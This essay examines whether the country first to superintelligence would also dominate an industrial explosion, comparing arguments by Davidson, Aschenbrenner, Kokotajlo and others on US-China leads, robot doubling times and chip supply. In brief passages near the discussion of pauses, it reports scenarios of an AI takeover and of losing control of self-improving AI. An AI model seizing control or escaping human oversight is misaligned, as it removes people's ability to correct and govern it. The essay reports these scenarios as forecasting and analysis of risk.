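# Would the Country That Leads in Superintelligence Also Win the Industrial Explosion?

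## What an industrial explosion is, and what it would mean to win one

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating growth in physical production, in which machines build more and better machines with little human labour. Robots would build new robot factories that produce more robots than the old ones, and output would grow faster than any human workforce could match. Most writing about the future of AI has dealt with the rapid improvement of the AI itself. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) asked what would happen once that improvement reached the physical economy in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. The paper comes from the research organisation Forethought and is the source of most of the subject's vocabulary.

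The country with the best AI may not have the most industry. American companies currently make the strongest AI models, while China has the world's largest manufacturing sector. If AI comes to outperform people at all mental work, the first country to have such AI (the leader) could still have a smaller industrial base than the country or bloc trying to catch up (the rival). A country's industrial base is its stock of factories, machines, robots, power supply, suppliers and skilled workers. Whether the leader's better AI could make up for a smaller industrial base depends a good deal on its lead, meaning how much later the rival reaches the same AI ability.

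### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all mental work at the level of a skilled person. It could draft a contract or design a gearbox, but it would need a robot to pick the gearbox up. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best people at nearly all mental work. Both definitions leave out physical skill, so a country could have superintelligence and still rely on manual labor for nearly everything it makes.

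An intelligence explosion would be rapid growth in AI ability that occurs when AI does the research that improves AI, and it would be the fast route from AGI to superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort (which also includes the computing power needed for experiments), and more effort produces more capable AI. For an explosion, the loop must be strong enough that progress keeps speeding up even when the stock of computing power stays fixed. The link from labour to effort is the doubtful one, because a laboratory with a million AI researchers and no additional chips might spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

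METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined the AI company Anthropic from the inside in October 2026. Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

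Cotra and Davidson drew different conclusions from the assessment. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson is more cautious. He thinks a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims that computing power holds research back, but that a shortage could still slow progress later, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". His caution seems right, since progress at a steady 1.9 times the old rate would be fast, but an explosion would require the rate to keep rising.

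### The three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to take over physical production in three stages: people working under AI direction, then factories that run without people, then very small machines that copy themselves.

The first stage needs no new robots. Manual workers carry phones with cameras and microphones, and AI follows the work and advises each person in real time. It uses the recordings to redesign whole factories' processes, and it coordinates large numbers of people on complicated projects, adjusting the plan as they go. Office workers, whose mental work no longer has much value, move into manual jobs. Davidson and Hadshar claim only that this will be possible, and they note that it might reduce people's freedom.

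They estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold, and they reach the number by multiplying three factors.

| Source of the gain | Range behind the estimate | Factor used |
|---|---|---|
| Workers perform like the best workers | 1.5 to 2 | 2 |
| Firms run like the best firms | 1.7 to 3.7 | 3 |
| Office workers switch to manual work | a guess | 2 |
| All three multiplied | about 5 to 15 | 12, rounded to 10 |

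The range for workers comes from studies of how much output varies between people doing the same job. Davidson and Hadshar used workers three standard deviations above the average but firms only two above, because AI without advanced robotics can do little about a firm's old equipment.

The lower part of the range looks more likely. A firm is productive partly because it employs good workers, so the factors for workers and firms probably count some of the same gain twice. And doubling the number of people at the same lathes and furnaces would not double the number of parts they make. Even a fivefold gain would still be enormous, since an economy growing at 3 percent a year takes 54 years to grow that much. But the gain would come only once, because people can only work so efficiently. When they reach that limit, growth depends on new machines again.

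A one-time gain still matters in a contest between countries, because one may get it before the other. A leader with half its rival's industrial base would still have half as much if both grew tenfold, but it would have five times as much if only the leader grew, until the rival made the same gain. How soon the leader gets the gain depends on adoption, the spread of a technology through a country's economy, which regulation and people's reluctance to change could delay. How soon the rival gets it depends partly on diffusion, the spread of a technology from one country to others through trade, copying, leaks or theft.

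In the second stage, robots gradually replace human workers. People would keep the jobs in which they still compare best with machines, until robots do every manual task better than the best human workers. Machines could then make more machines without human help. Davidson and Hadshar have in mind equipment spread across many factories that can reproduce as a whole, with each piece making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, rather than a single robot building a copy of itself. Many of the early robots may have a human shape because today's equipment suits human operators, but later designs could take other shapes.

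This is the stage that would make the growth explosive. As long as some essential part of the work needs people, the number of people limits how many machines a country can build and run. Without that limit, every new machine adds to the capacity to make more. The usual measure of speed is the doubling time, which is how long a quantity such as the number of robots takes to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively put the first doubling time at around a year. If robot technology stood still, the doubling time would stay the same and growth would be exponential. But manufacturers tend to get better at making things as they make more of them, which would shorten the doubling time and make growth superexponential. For example, if robots become twice as easy to make, a doubling time of twelve months falls to six, and later perhaps to three.

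The third stage begins when factories of ordinary size cannot build large objects any faster. Smaller objects are quicker to build because they have more surface for their volume, so they can absorb more material for their weight. Bacteria, for example, copy themselves faster than larger organisms do. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect designers to keep shrinking machines until they reach nanotechnology, which means machines at the atomic scale that can build a very wide range of structures. They think the amount of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks.

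This stage has the least evidence of the three. Bacteria show that tiny self-copying things can exist, but they don't make complex machines such as turbines, and Davidson and Hadshar accept that organisms so simple may be unable to progress to making them. This uncertainty matters little to the contest between countries, because robot factories would be enough to start the feedback loop. None of the three stages is inevitable, since people could choose to stop.

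### Why industry would start later and grow more slowly

Davidson and Hadshar expect the intelligence explosion to start before the industrial one because mental work is easier to automate than physical work. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than the physical economy does. It also produces documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings that AI can learn from, whereas data on how people handle objects is expensive to gather. And the work takes place entirely on computers, so it avoids mechanical problems such as jams and leaks.

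They give two reasons why industrial growth would then be slower as well. One is that AI technology is improving faster than robot technology. The computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. Together, these gains double the effective computation a dollar buys about every eight months. For robots, Davidson and Hadshar guess that efficiency doubles every one to four years. That range reflects figures from Goldman Sachs, which forecast that robot costs would fall by 15 to 20 percent a year and later estimated that they had fallen by 40 percent. At the fast end, robots would be improving almost as quickly as AI, which weakens this reason.

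The other, stronger reason is that a laboratory can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as training ends, but a company that had perfected a humanoid robot would need years to produce millions. Training an AI system takes months, while building a complex factory often takes more than a year.

So the leader would probably have superintelligence for a while with factories only modestly better than the ones it started with. A lead of several years might outlast this period, but a lead of a few months could run out, and the rival would then enter the robot stage with AI just as good. The two explosions would also reinforce each other, because robot factories could greatly increase the supply of chips and electricity that AI runs on.

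### Three meanings of winning

A country might count as winning an industrial explosion if it ended up with the largest share of world output. This is a low bar, because some country always has the largest share, and a quarter of the total may be enough if output is spread across many countries.

It is much harder for a country to have more than half of world output and a share that is still rising. Such a country is growing faster than the rest of the world combined, so its share keeps rising until growth rates change. Suppose it starts with 55 percent and doubles its output every year, while the rest of the world takes two years to double. Its share rises to 71 percent after two years and 83 percent after four.

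The most demanding meaning of winning is gaining a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a superiority large enough to permit complete world domination. This requires the power to coerce other countries, which depends on more than economic output. The United States had the world's largest economy throughout the Cold War, and the Soviet economy was much smaller. But by the later decades of that conflict, the United States could not dominate the Soviet Union, because Soviet nuclear missiles could have destroyed American cities.

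A country could also have a decisive strategic advantage with only a modest share of output, if it had a weapon that disarmed everyone else. Davidson and Hadshar think that if the industrial explosion is fast, a nation leading in both AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. Two people can therefore name different winners without really disagreeing. One may argue that China's factories would give it the largest share of output, another that American AI would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, and for a time both could be right.

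### Why the question is live in late 2026

AI already does a measurable part of AI research, and its share is growing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), updates a well-known chart of the longest tasks that AI models can finish, measured by how long the tasks take people. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best models now finish jobs that would take a person several days. These are mostly tasks with checkable answers. When METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Figures from real work are lower but also rising. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published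 in November, covers research tasks that the company's staff hand to AI agents, programs that work through a job on their own. The Rundown AI reports that between March and October the agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours, though part of the rise may come from staff choosing better what to delegate. The agents succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but only 25 percent of tasks involving complex code for running finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that projections from METR's chart overstate the length of task that OpenAI's agents can reliably do at work by a factor of 33. That is a good reason to distrust forecasts that give a date for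 superintelligence, but even the success rates OpenAI measured roughly doubled in seven months. In an earlier post in September, OpenAI said that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

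## The view that the first country to superintelligence wins both contests

Some forecasters think the country that wins the race for better AI will also end up with the most industry. In their view, a small lead in AI quickly becomes a large gap in ability, and the leader uses its better AI to design robots and weapons that its rival cannot match. Its robot factories then multiply until the rest of the world cannot keep up. The leader can start with a smaller industrial base than its rival because it soon outgrows that base.

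Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this view in 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the race to superintelligence. He wants the United States to win and treats China as the rival, but most of his reasoning would apply equally to China if it reached superintelligence first.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument starts with the number of AI researchers. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner estimates that the AI chips available by about 2027 could run AI models that do as much thinking as 100 million people. He assumes tens of millions of chips, each costing about a dollar an hour. A dollar bought about 33,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, so the chips could produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that equals some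 200 million people. He sets half the chips aside for experiments, which leaves about 100 million.

Leading laboratories had a few hundred researchers each, so research effort would grow about a millionfold. Aschenbrenner expects progress to speed up only tenfold, because the AI researchers would share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. That would still fit a decade of progress into a year and lead from AGI to superintelligence.

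He also gives a slower timetable, in which AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, by at least 3 times a year later and by 10 times in 2028 or 2029. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, which is close to the first step. The argument depends on the later steps, which are still forecasts.

If AI did improve that fast, a rival only months behind could still have roughly human-level AI when the leader's was far beyond that. The leader would then put its AI to work on robots. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner says he thinks robot hardware is nearly good enough already and the hard part is the software, which is the kind of problem AI would be best at solving. He allows a few years for testing and for building the first robots by ordinary means. After that, he expects an "industrial explosion" in which the economy grows by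 30 percent a year or more, possibly doubling several times a year. He expects the leader's economy to dwarf those behind it within a decade.

Growth of 30 percent a year would achieve this only if the rival never built a robot economy of its own. If two countries start at equal size and one grows at 30 percent a year for ten years while the other grows at 3 percent, the first ends up about ten times as large. But if the second country also reaches 30 percent two years after the first, the ratio stops rising at 1.6. If both instead reached two doublings a year, the same delay would leave the first about fifteen times as large. So Aschenbrenner's argument requires either growth at the very top of his range or a rival that cannot build a robot economy.

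Weapons are one way to stop a rival from following. Aschenbrenner's analogy is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. *Situational Awareness* estimates that a similar advantage would require a lead of one to three years in superintelligence. It adds that robot factories could supply millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

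His own figures point to the upper end of that range. He expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, a speed-up of a little over ten times, so a lead of two or three years would be needed to open a gap of 20 or 30 years. He argues that a lead of months could be enough because early superintelligence might disable a rival's forces by hacking, before any robot factories exist. That may be possible, but the leader would have won by force, without any contribution from its industry.

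### What six months could be worth

Forecasters often measure the gap between two AI systems in effective compute, the amount of computation that went into a system adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms. A laboratory that doubles its computation and makes its algorithms five times as efficient has ten times as much effective compute. A tenfold increase is one order of magnitude, so six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million. Aschenbrenner puts the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI models released four years apart, at about five orders of magnitude. He likens it to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student.

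The estimate that a six-month lead could equal six orders of magnitude comes from Davidson, in a 2025 exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had just published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an intelligence explosion happens within a few years. Davidson's estimate assumed the pace of that scenario. He thought a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, much smarter and thinking four times as fast. That would be a far bigger advantage than the United States has had over China in the past 70 years.

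At other speeds, the same six months are worth much less.

| Pace of AI progress | Orders of magnitude in six months | Leader's advantage in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's trend before any speed-up | 0.5 | 3 times |
| The same trend, 1.9 times as fast | about 1 | 9 times |
| Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion | 2.5 | about 300 times |
| *AI 2027* | 6 | 1 million times |

The trend assumes that better algorithms and more computation each add about half an order of magnitude a year. The next row assumes that the speed-up METR found carries over to effective compute, which is uncertain. Even so, the table shows how much the view depends on speeds nobody has yet observed. A ninefold advantage is useful, but a rival with cheap power and many chips might make up much of it.

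Kokotajlo (2019) had earlier used history instead to estimate how long a lead would need to be. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, he argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, he reasoned, a lead of about four months to three years would be enough.

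He later found a mistake in this and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and both find 10 new ideas a year, so the rival is three years behind. If both start finding 100 ideas a year, the rival needs less than four months to find those 30. So when progress speeds up for everyone, a lead in time shrinks unless the leader's stock of private ideas grows just as fast.

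The correction weakens this view most if countries draw on the same public research, and less if the leader makes most of its discoveries itself and keeps them secret, as Kokotajlo expects of a company whose researchers are all AI. In the 2025 exchange he still converted leads in much the same way, saying that with progress 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years of military technology.

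### How a small country could outgrow the world

Kokotajlo thinks it obvious that the United States could outgrow the world if it had a six-month lead at the speeds in *AI 2027*. He has also argued that even a small country could do it with a large enough head start, if nobody attacked it or cut it off with a very strong embargo or blockade. He was certain that a head start of years would be enough and thought that months might be.

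His example was Israel, which he first imagined six months ahead with 5 percent of the world's AI computing power. He dropped that version because the United States, with more than ten times as much computing power, would catch up quickly. He then simply supposed that Israel had superintelligence and the United States needed six more months to get it. Israel would sell software, drugs, films and advice to the world and spend the money on minerals and machines. By the time the United States was converting its factories to make their first robots, Israel would be making advanced ones in large numbers.

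On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Kokotajlo described how the conversion might work. An AI company reaches superintelligence while the outside world has hardly changed. It buys car factories or partners with their owners, because robots need much the same parts and materials as cars. It also hires people to work under the AI's direction. The robots they make then build more factories, mines and machine tools.

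*AI 2027* allows about a year for this. The estimate is based on the Second World War, when American car factories switched to aircraft and output rose by orders of magnitude, and on a guess that superintelligence could make such a change five times faster. Kokotajlo based the factor of five on Elon Musk, who he thinks may build up industry about twice as fast as other top industrialists. He told 80,000 Hours that superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. He thinks a robot economy might eventually double every few weeks, because grass can already grow that fast.

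The factor of five is a guess about the effect of better management, which cannot shorten every delay in building a factory. Kokotajlo argues that wartime economies also overcame regulation and shortages. That is fair, but wartime America also had the world's largest car industry to convert. A small country would have to buy factories abroad, where other governments could tax or seize them.

### What if the intelligence explosion levels off first?

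Davidson accepted much of this, including that a country six months behind might be too slow to copy the leader's inventions during the intelligence explosion. But he expected the explosion to level off as easy improvements ran out, and the rival would then reach AI about as good as the leader's. If industrial growth still had years to run, the rival could compete for most of it.

Some levelling off is almost certain. Aschenbrenner notes in *Situational Awareness* that algorithms cannot become 25 orders of magnitude more efficient than GPT-4's, because training a model as good as GPT-4 would then take only a handful of calculations. At the pace of *AI 2027*, about 12 orders of magnitude a year, algorithms would reach that ceiling in roughly two years, and the true ceiling is probably lower. The rapid progress that makes a six-month lead so valuable would therefore also make the levelling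 off come sooner. More chips could keep AI improving after that, but they would first have to be manufactured.

Kokotajlo granted that trailing countries might catch up, or nearly, if AI levelled off and many years of industrial growth followed, but he doubts this would happen. He expects the two explosions to overlap, with the leader owning more than half of the world's productive capital (factories, machines and robots, weighted by how useful they are for further growth) before its rival closes a six-month gap in AI. Davidson agreed that this would be enough to keep the leader ahead. Once both sides have equally good AI, the one with more productive capital builds more machines, learns more from building them and improves faster.

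The disagreement is therefore about how fast robots and factories can double at the moment AI levels off. Suppose the leader starts with a quarter of the world's productive capital and no other country's capital grows. To pass half within six months, the leader needs a doubling time of less than four months. Starting from 5 percent, it needs a doubling time of six weeks. If doubling takes a year, Davidson and Hadshar's tentative figure for the first robots, the leader goes from 25 percent to only 32 percent in six months.

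On those numbers Davidson's argument is stronger, but the one-year figure may be too slow here because it describes robots built soon after AGI. By the end of an intelligence explosion, the AI designing them would be much more capable. Davidson conceded this when discussing whether a single company could outgrow the world. It made him think that outcome more plausible, though he would still bet against it, and he said it was hard to know whether doubling times could fall below three months so soon. Kokotajlo called *AI 2027* an "extremely unconfident best guess". He put the probability of the fastest version, in which superintelligence develops nanotechnology in under three months, at more than 5 but less than 50 percent.

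Kokotajlo also argues that the leader might sabotage its rivals' AI projects to stop them from ever catching up. Davidson thought this was the strongest objection to his own view. But it changes the claim, because the leader would no longer be winning simply by outgrowing the world. It would also need its rivals to leave it in peace while it sabotaged them, and they would have every reason to strike first.

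So Kokotajlo must assume either that industry is doubling at least every few months by the time AI levels off, or that the leader can hold its rivals back. Davidson must assume that industry grows more slowly than that, and that the rival keeps its computing power and factories intact until its AI catches up. A rival with equally good AI but only a tenth of the leader's chips could run far fewer copies and would still be behind.

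### Who else holds the view, and what they concede

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert writing, calls this family of views the "dominance doctrine". Its proponents believe that once AI does most AI research, any gap between the leader and others can only grow, and that the leader can turn it into a decisive strategic advantage. Besides Aschenbrenner, the survey cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has written that a temporary lead might become a durable one. It also cites Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who compared a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. These writers say much more about AI and weapons than about factories, so they support the first half of Aschenbrenner's argument better than the second.

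According to Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted in a pitch to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. This prediction has already been partly tested. In May 2026 Anthropic itself wrote that Chinese AI was close behind, which it blamed on evasion of export controls and on copying from American models. It argued that the United States and its allies could still "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they acted soon. A two-year lead would weaken Davidson's objection considerably, because even if the number of robots doubled only once a year, it would quadruple in that time, provided the leader could start building them at once.

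Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, are less sure that a lead would last. Their *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) treats lasting dominance and a temporary gain as possible results of an early lead in AGI, and offers a way to tell which is more likely. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that believing in an overwhelming first-mover advantage is itself dangerous, because it could drive countries into an all-out race.

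Kokotajlo would agree with much of that warning. He told 80,000 Hours that he hoped governments would make a deal instead of racing, and in 2026 he discussed *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence, with Lawfare, a national security publication. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to race, but with enough of a lead to pause, perhaps for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, to make sure its AI is safe. A country that paused for that long would give up the six months that were supposed to win it the industrial contest.

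The pause matters because the view assumes that people stay in control of superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues invoke the conquistadors, but they think that letting AI improve itself at full speed would likely lead to losing control of it. In the main ending of *AI 2027*, the AI takes over and neither country wins.

Supporters of this view also concede that China could pull ahead. Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that in a decade China added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and that it could outbuild America in the largest AI data centres. He thinks it could steal the algorithms it lacked, or even a finished AI system, and then overtake a more cautious leader. Amodei goes further in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, saying that if the two countries had equally good AI, China's large industrial base could help it take a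 commanding lead in everything else.

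## The view that the stronger industrial power could win from second place

A country could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial contest if it put slightly worse AI to work in factories much faster than the leader did. Its AI would have to become good enough to run robots before the leader's economy grew too far ahead to catch. China is the usual example, because it has more manufacturing than the United States and its government has more power to decide what gets built.

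Davidson and his colleague William MacAskill discussed the idea in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast. They considered why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether such a regime could lose the race to AGI but later dominate industry. They also discussed why having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. If so, even a modest advantage in building could determine which country wins.

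In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson also expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if it has a big lead, because most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere. For example, American AI might direct the workers in a German factory, and the robots they made would be in Germany, ready to make more. This would help countries that could buy American AI, but China might have to rely on its own.

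### Staying close behind in AI

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explained how China might win from second place. He divided the AI race into computing power, models and applications. The United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, which he reckoned gave it a lead of one to two years in models. But he thought China was likely to lead in applications, especially those involving hardware, because it already outdoes America at most advanced manufacturing and at building solar power and high-speed rail.

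Some observers call China's strategy "fast follow". China spends about ten years catching up in chip production while smuggling in American chips and stealing American techniques, so that its models stay one or two years behind instead of four or five. It uses those models in robots, drones and weapons, while America's better models mostly run in data centres, answering questions. Perry World House's conference report *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025) similarly describes the United States as leading in models, computing power and investment but lagging in adoption and public trust, while China has concentrated on building existing models into its economy and government.

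The strategy depends heavily on smuggling. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if the smuggling stopped, but only 10 times as much if it continued.

He also thinks the strategy makes sense only for people who do not expect superintelligence, and he says the Chinese mostly don't. If American AI became superintelligent while Chinese AI was a year or two behind, China's advantage in robots and drones would look much less impressive. A lag that long would be disastrous for China at the speeds Kokotajlo expects, but less so if AI levelled off while industry was still growing, as Davidson expects.

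The best support for this strategy is that a follower might not need superintelligence to start its own industrial explosion. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used American government figures on what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He assumed 2017 production methods and AI that could do human work but nothing beyond it, and output still doubled about once a year. So a rival's growth could take off as soon as its AI reached human level. The leader's superintelligence would then help only as far as it made the leader's factories multiply faster or produce something better, such as weapons the rival could not match.

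### Capital, permits and jobs

An automated economy grows faster when more of its output goes into building machines, and a strong government might be able to raise that share. On Binder's figures, an economy that reinvests nearly everything doubles in about 12 months, while one that reinvests half takes 20. Suppose a democracy reinvests half of its output, and a dictatorship starts from the same size a year later but reinvests nearly everything. The dictatorship would catch up 18 months after it started, and two and a half years after that it would be twice as large.

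But a democracy might not consume so much. Binder expects the companies and countries that control the machines to reinvest most of the output to stay competitive. The current AI boom supports his view, since companies such as Google and Microsoft are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres though no government has ordered them to. Alexander sees no Chinese equivalent.

State direction can also waste money. Guo and Xu (2026, *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*) accept that the Communist Party can mobilise massive resources, because it controls the banks and the courts and commands even private firms. They think this produces isolated successes, such as the Soviet launch of Sputnik, but that an industrial revolution needs a long series of innovations that build on one another. They also say that heavy borrowing for AI and chips has deepened concern about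 China's debts.

China's faster permitting is a more convincing advantage. A large American factory or power station may need an environmental review, local planning approval and a connection to the grid, and its opponents can often sue. In China the state owns urban land and the party controls the courts, so opponents have little chance of stopping a project that officials want.

American data centres face public opposition as well. Faster, Please!, a newsletter on technology and growth, has asked how they lost their "social license", or public acceptance. Blocking them would especially harm the United States, since its largest lead is in computing power.

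Rules on how people use AI could slow adoption too. Alexander's example is a 2024 Colorado law. It required schools, hospitals and businesses that made decisions with AI to check every year for discrimination, notify everyone affected and let them appeal. He thinks rules like this help China more than safety rules for AI companies do, which he estimates add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training a model.

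Competition limits how much any of this can hold the United States back. Binder argues that if one state keeps robots out, the factories will be built in a neighboring state. In an interview with Forethought, he put the doubling time of an automated economy at roughly a year even under heavy regulation. The larger danger for the United States is a late start. If output doubles every year, a country that waits an extra year for permission to begin will have half the output it would otherwise have had, for as long as the doubling continues. Binder thinks that if the whole country refused the robots and China accepted them, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base.

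It is much less clear that China would tolerate job losses better. Alexander says it can override such concerns more easily, but he gives no evidence. A government that never faces an election can ignore angry workers for longer, but it may also fear them more, because they have no peaceful way to replace it. China already has high unemployment, according to Guo and Xu, so mass layoffs would come at a bad time. Binder thinks the rush to build robots could at first draw more people into factories, which would offset some of the job losses, especially where there are many factories.

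Authoritarian states have not generally grown faster than democracies. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) found that dictatorships with established institutions grew about as fast as democracies. Slower growth was mainly a problem in dictatorships where one person or a small elite held power, and it came from some combination of low private investment, poor public services and conflict. China is hard to classify because it has a large, well-established party bureaucracy, but Xi Jinping has concentrated a great deal of power in himself. All of this growth depended on human workers, and state control might work better in an economy that did not. For now, China's factories are a better reason to expect it to win than its form of government.

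### Would weak demand hold China back?

Guo and Xu argue that industrial revolutions need buyers as well as producers. High wages give American firms a reason to automate, and rich households can afford what the firms make. China is stuck with weak demand, overcapacity, high unemployment and falling prices. They think automation cannot fix these problems because the cause is political: the state controls key resources in ways that hold down household incomes and discourage people from starting businesses.

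Their argument is strong for the next few years, when Chinese companies must still pay for new robots by selling things to people. Falling prices make such investments less attractive and old debts harder to repay. Foreign customers can make up for some of the weak demand at home. In a working paper, Yean finds that since 1990 autocracies have tended to do better economically, especially in trade, because they could compete for customers abroad despite weak consumption at home. But other countries can close their markets, and would have a strong reason to if they thought Chinese exports were paying for an industrial explosion.

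Once robots could do most of the work, consumer demand would matter much less. The automated economy Binder describes produces mainly machinery, materials, energy and factories, so the main customers for its robots would be the builders of more robot factories. Overcapacity might even become useful, because Binder expects the first rush of investment to push up the prices of physical goods and bring idle factories back into production. Spare car factories would be particularly valuable for making robots.

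Low wages would be only a small obstacle by then. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour, and in about seven months if the labour cost $6 an hour. Few factory owners would turn down an investment that paid for itself in under a year.

Guo and Xu also argue that no industrial revolution has begun outside advanced democratic capitalism. Calling Britain democratic when the first one began there is a stretch, since only a small minority of people could vote. Liao, in *Industrialization Before Liberal Democracy, Part I*, adds that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all industrialised under authoritarian governments. Guo and Xu could reply that these countries were catching up with technology that others had invented, but a fast follower would be doing the same. China has also gone beyond copying. Asialink's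 *How China achieved innovation without freedom* notes that many Western observers wrongly expected it to remain a "copycat nation" unless its politics changed.

Chips are a more serious obstacle than demand. Guo and Xu put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. With a fifth of America's computing power, China could run only about a fifth as many equally capable AIs to work as engineers and factory managers, however many robots it had for them to direct.

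### From robots to chips to an AI lead

China's industry might eventually solve the chip shortage. Romeo Dean, who worked on *AI 2027*, described how this could happen in a scenario where superintelligence arrives in the 2030s. He wrote it in three days, largely from intuition and without much research, to encourage other people to write their own. He still thought it was close to the future he expected, though he has since changed his mind about some details.

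The story splits in 2032, and China wins in the branch where AI improves gradually. China's success begins with lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones, and China cannot buy them. In late 2026 China triples its spending on the chip industry to about $120 billion a year, and by about 2030 it is making its own machines and using them to mass-produce advanced chips.

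Over the same years, AI becomes good enough at controlling robots for factory and construction work. Each country spends about $400 billion on robots, but China makes them for a fifth of the price and so has five times as many. It uses them to build and run chip factories. Cheap robots, equipment and energy lower the cost of each chip, and China's chip output grows faster than that of the United States and its allies.

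| Dean's assumptions | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in 2032 | 200 million | 40 million |
| Cost of a robot in 2032 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Growth in AI chip output, 2031 to 2034 | 8 times | 4 times (with allies) |
| Cost of making a chip as powerful as Nvidia's H100, 2034 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Price that AI companies pay for it | $500 | $2,500 |

By 2034 China is producing more AI computing power than the West. Each side tries to sabotage the other's AI projects, and China blockades Taiwan, which cuts the American supply of new chips by 40 percent. China automates AI research first, runs more AI researchers and reaches superintelligence four months ahead of the United States. The superintelligence then takes charge of nearly a billion robots, and the robot economy starts to double every month. Once China has a missile defence that can stop an American attack, the United States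 surrenders.

So in this scenario, China's industrial strength has moved it from second place to first in AI by the time superintelligence arrives. Davidson similarly wrote that China might rise above half of world output if it came to lead in AI, especially if superintelligence required a massive industrial build-out.

The numbers in the table support a Chinese lead less firmly than the story does. Chinese AI companies pay a fifth of the American price for the same computing power, but an American chip costs only twice as much to make. The rest of the difference is profit for American suppliers. In the scenario, the United States also spends two to three times as much on AI chips as China does. If American companies could buy at cost, and factories could keep up with the orders, that money would buy at least as much computing power as China had. To get ahead, China would therefore need more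 than robots and cheap energy. Its suppliers would also have to go without profit while American suppliers kept theirs. A government that controls its banks and companies might be able to arrange this.

The growth rates also leave little margin. China makes half as much AI computing power as the West at about the time it masters advanced lithography. If it were still at half in 2031 and grew eightfold by 2034 while the West grew fourfold, it would only draw level.

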